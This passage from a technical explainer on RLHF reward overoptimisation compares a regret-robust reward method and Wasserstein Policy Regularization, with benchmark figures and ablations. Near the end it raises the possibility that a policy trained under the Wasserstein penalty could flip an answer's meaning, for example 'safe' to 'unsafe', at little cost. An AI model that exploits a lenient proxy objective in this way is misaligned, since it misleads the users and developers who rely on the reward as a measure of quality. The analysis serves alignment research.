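In the comparison above, that version reached a peak gold score of 1.43, at a KL of 32.5. GRPO reached 1.27 and standard robust optimisation 0.79. A simpler version that gives the whole bonus to one sampled response peaked at 1.17, below both PPO and GRPO, so the regret criterion isn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set the initial δ and tune other settings. A developer would need a comparable source of better judgements, and could also use it to improve the reward model.

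The method could be applied to a critic-trained reward, but it wouldn't fully repair a wrong ranking. In the earlier programming example, the critic scored A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0, while their true rewards were 2, 1 and -2. Ignoring a constant offset, the errors add up to 3. With δ = 3, the regret-robust policy chooses B two thirds of the time and A one third, for a mean true reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for always choosing B and 2 for always choosing A. With δ = 1, the policy still always chooses B.

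### A Wasserstein penalty on the policy

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy and keeps the reward the same. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of each token separately, so it ignores the fact that "kitten" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is. The paper's method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), penalises moving probability from one token to another less when their embeddings are similar.

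At each position in a response, WPR works as follows:

1. Take the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference.
2. Set the cost of moving probability between two tokens to the distance between their embeddings in the reference model.
3. Compute an approximate transport plan with an entropy term, using a fast iterative procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm.
4. Read off the penalty for the sampled token from the solution and subtract it, times β, from the reward.

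To save computation, the method uses only the most likely tokens and each token's nearest neighbours. Each training step takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred WPR's answers to those of the KL-trained policy 60.8% of the time on summarisation and 61.6% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summarisation was 53.2%, which could be due to chance if it comes from 250 comparisons, as in the main experiment. On MT-Bench, WPR scored 4.27 and the usual KL penalty 4.00, but a different penalty that uses no token distances scored 4.26.

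Computing the transport more accurately, by running more Sinkhorn iterations, didn't necessarily help. The win rate on summarisation was 32.8% with 5 iterations, 60.8% with 10 and 53.6% with 30. Some of WPR's advantage may therefore come from the particular strength and shape of its approximate penalty.

These comparisons use finished policies, so they don't show whether WPR delays the point where true quality starts to fall. WPR's leniency could also be a risk, because embeddings often place opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" close together when they occur in similar contexts. A policy could then reverse the meaning of an answer with little penalty.

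Na and colleagues also tried using a critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the policy and the reference. They report in a footnote that it didn't regularise the policy enough and led to worse performance. This is a reason for caution about training critics on language model outputs, but they give no figures. Their critic also had to compare a changing policy with its reference, which is a different task from learning from fixed preference data.

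A developer might combine a Lipschitz reward with a Wasserstein penalty, since the bound at the start of this section depends on the Wasserstein distance. The penalty's weight, β, would need to be chosen carefully. If the reward and penalty use the same ground metric, moving the policy a distance of W1 raises the score by at most L · W1 and adds a penalty of β · W1. When β ≥ L, no change improves the objective, so the best policy is the reference. A KL penalty has no such threshold. It grows with the square of a small change in the probabilities, so a small enough step towards higher-scoring responses always raises the score by more than the penalty.
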